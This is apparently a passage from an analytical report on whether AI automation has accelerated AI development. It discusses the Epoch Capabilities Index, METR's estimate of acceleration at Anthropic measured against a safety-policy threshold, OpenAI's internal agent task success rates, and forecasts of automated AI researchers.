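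Researchers have proposed ways to gather evidence that would be harder to explain away. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, which would support the expanding pie view. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much less they discover with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the self-improvement loop soon. If it would barely help, companies could add millions of AI researchers and make little extra progress until they had built more data centres.

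## Whether AI progress has sped up, and what forecasters infer

If automation were already greatly speeding up AI development, AI systems should be improving faster than before. They did start to improve faster in 2024, but that was too early for coding agents to be the main cause. The evidence of a second speed-up, in 2026, comes mostly from inside Anthropic.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the test no longer separates them, and a harder replacement is useless for older models that would all score close to zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

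1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This puts two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests they did take.

The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, a model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 164 would score 89%. The best models now gain roughly 14 points a year.

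### The speed-up of 2024

The top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The earlier rate is uncertain because few models and benchmarks from those years overlap. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4's score could be from 115 to 133, a range wider than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. In a September 2026 update, it found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The rate for other models is low partly because GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points.

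*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted new data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated this with later dates. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

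The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them much to work under those conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

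Given the timing, automated research is unlikely to have caused this acceleration. Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in early 2025. AI was contributing in other ways by 2024, such as writing and grading training data, but the main change was a training method that people had developed. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without much automation.

### The trend since then

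If automation had sped up progress again, the top scores of 2026 should be rising further above the line that began in September 2024. The table compares record scores with that line.

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
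| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 |

Up to June, the top public score kept rising in a straight line, with no sign of acceleration, while AI went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind the leaders and still close to that line.

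Fable 5.2 is the first clear departure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report its score of 174, which is about five months ahead of the trend. By Epoch AI's method, nine out of ten new record-holders at that date should score between 164 and 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, the record would now be about 183. A score of 174 implies a pace about 1.4 times the old one, but this estimate relies on a single model, and the next one could be closer to the trend.

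### Algorithmic efficiency

The ECI rises both when companies use more computing power and when they use better methods. Researchers try to isolate the effect of better methods by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. The effects of automated research should appear in this measure first, because agents can improve software much faster than anyone can build chips.

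Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Epoch AI compared models' capabilities with the computing used to train them and concluded that developers need about one-sixth as much computing each year to reach the same capability. Chan and colleagues use the same study for their doubling time of 4.5 months. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year for their feedback calculation. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, though Chan and colleagues note that cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

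The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Those based on how well a model predicts text miss improvements from later training, which benchmark-based estimates include. The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from that of more computing, because the two increased together for years.

These estimates differ too much for anyone to detect a doubling of the pace from them. If efficiency had been improving 3-fold a year, doubling the pace would make it 9-fold a year, because each half-year would bring the improvement that used to take a whole year. Both figures are within the range of researchers' estimates for the same period.

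According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a more direct measure, the perplexity of models after pre-training. It published how its own models have improved on this measure over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity changes smoothly and has no ceiling like a benchmark's, so each company's figures over time could show a change of pace sooner. Companies would still need to publish figures for computing power alongside them.

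### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to judge whether AI has doubled its rate of progress, and whether the doubling has lasted. The second condition matters because progress comes in steps, as new models are released. A company that normally gains 14 points a year gains 3.5 in a quarter, so a single model 3.5 points above the trend doubles the pace for that quarter, even if nothing else has changed.

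In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 said the company had not met this threshold. That month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said progress had become drastically faster because AI was building AI. The two statements are compatible, if only because "drastically" has no agreed size. Zvi reports that the system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, a big change but not a doubling.

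METR's November assessment put the figure higher. Its main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training wasn't the reason.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The 1.4 figure is about the pace implied by Fable 5.2's public score.

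The case for a speed-up also depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Zvi writes that, with public models alone, you could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Such a jump might come simply from training a larger model. The three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October continue the steeper trend, which makes a one-off jump less likely. But three models is a small sample, and a company may do better on its own benchmarks than on other people's.

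Lorica adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for 0.72 of the increase, giving

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

By this simple calculation, Anthropic has fallen a little short of a doubling due to AI. The same calculation gives 2.44 at the top of METR's interval and 1.4 at the bottom, so it is unclear from the data which side of the threshold the company is on. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

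The finding deserves some weight because, according to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected to see much acceleration. But the 80% is based largely on material that Anthropic removed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

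### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

Naam thinks that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He looks instead at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give to agents, and at how long those tasks can be before the agents succeed less than 80% of the time. He writes that this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

OpenAI's own summary of its data gives a very different impression. OpenAI reports that from March to October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

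Both descriptions can be right. METR's curve for the time horizon can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's four numbers by treating the two groups as tasks of three and six hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time doubled about every five months, compared with every three to four months on METR's tests. The length at 80% success barely grew, which is the slow growth Naam describes. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, without becoming reliable at short ones. The 80% row is only suggestive, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

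Naam is therefore right that real work lags far behind the benchmarks. METR measured the best public model at about a working week in September, roughly 17 times the 50% figure here. He is less persuasive if he means that agents have stopped getting more useful, because a researcher who can check results quickly gains a lot when the success rate on a long task rises from 13% to 35%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Epoch AI also got mixed results when it tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch concluded the models could "not yet" replace its staff.

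OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, the second answer means that 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That is far below the fourfold and twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported, perhaps because people answer more carefully when they have to say what they would give up. It is close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, though the two measure different things.

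### Why totals can't show the cause

Much else changed besides automation. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 covered by Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year from 2022 to 2025. METR's finding about training compute rules out one of these changes as an explanation for faster progress at Anthropic, but a company can also progress faster by running more experiments or hiring better researchers.

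The effects of automation also take time to appear. A large training run can last three months or more, and testing and release come after that. Claude led almost none of the work at Anthropic as late as February 2026, so agents capable of leading the work contributed little to most of the models in the public record. If those agents are as useful as the index suggests, the effect should show up mainly in models from late 2026 onwards, of which Fable 5.2 might be an early example.

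The biggest problem is that nobody knows how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose ideas had become harder to find, so that people working without AI would have made only 70% as much progress as the year before, but AI made them 1.4 times as productive. Progress would then be 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 times the previous year's, which is almost unchanged. A steady trend therefore can't rule out substantial help from AI. It does count against a feedback loop strong enough to outweigh everything that slows research down, which an intelligence explosion would require.

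### Forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than today's agents need. OpenAI supports the target with internal measurements and its claim that it reached its previous goal, the "research intern", on time. "Less human input" is a loose criterion, so OpenAI could declare success for a wide range of results.

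The date could slip for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay that he expects progress to depend more and more on how confidently companies can monitor their models, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI has since said that its reports on research acceleration don't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

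Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations of METR's time horizon in which AI completes research projects of several months by mid-2028. They say the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that rate continued, AI would reach this point sooner. Three months of work is about 500 hours, and a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach that length in fewer than four doublings, by August 2027. If the doubling time slowed to six months, mid-2028 would still be about right.

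The starting point affects the forecast more than the rate does. If the length of task AI can complete started instead at the 2 hours 21 minutes estimated from OpenAI's real tasks and doubled every five months, it would reach 500 hours around the end of 2029. Even then, AI would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time. Both calculations also assume that a steady trend on tasks lasting hours will continue for projects lasting months, which may involve kinds of work that the shorter tasks leave out.

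The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on the same trend. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027. The group also forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than an automated researcher, because people could still choose every experiment. Zvi thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But that would also require AI to make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, and by McCandlish's account, METR concluded that it can't yet do so.
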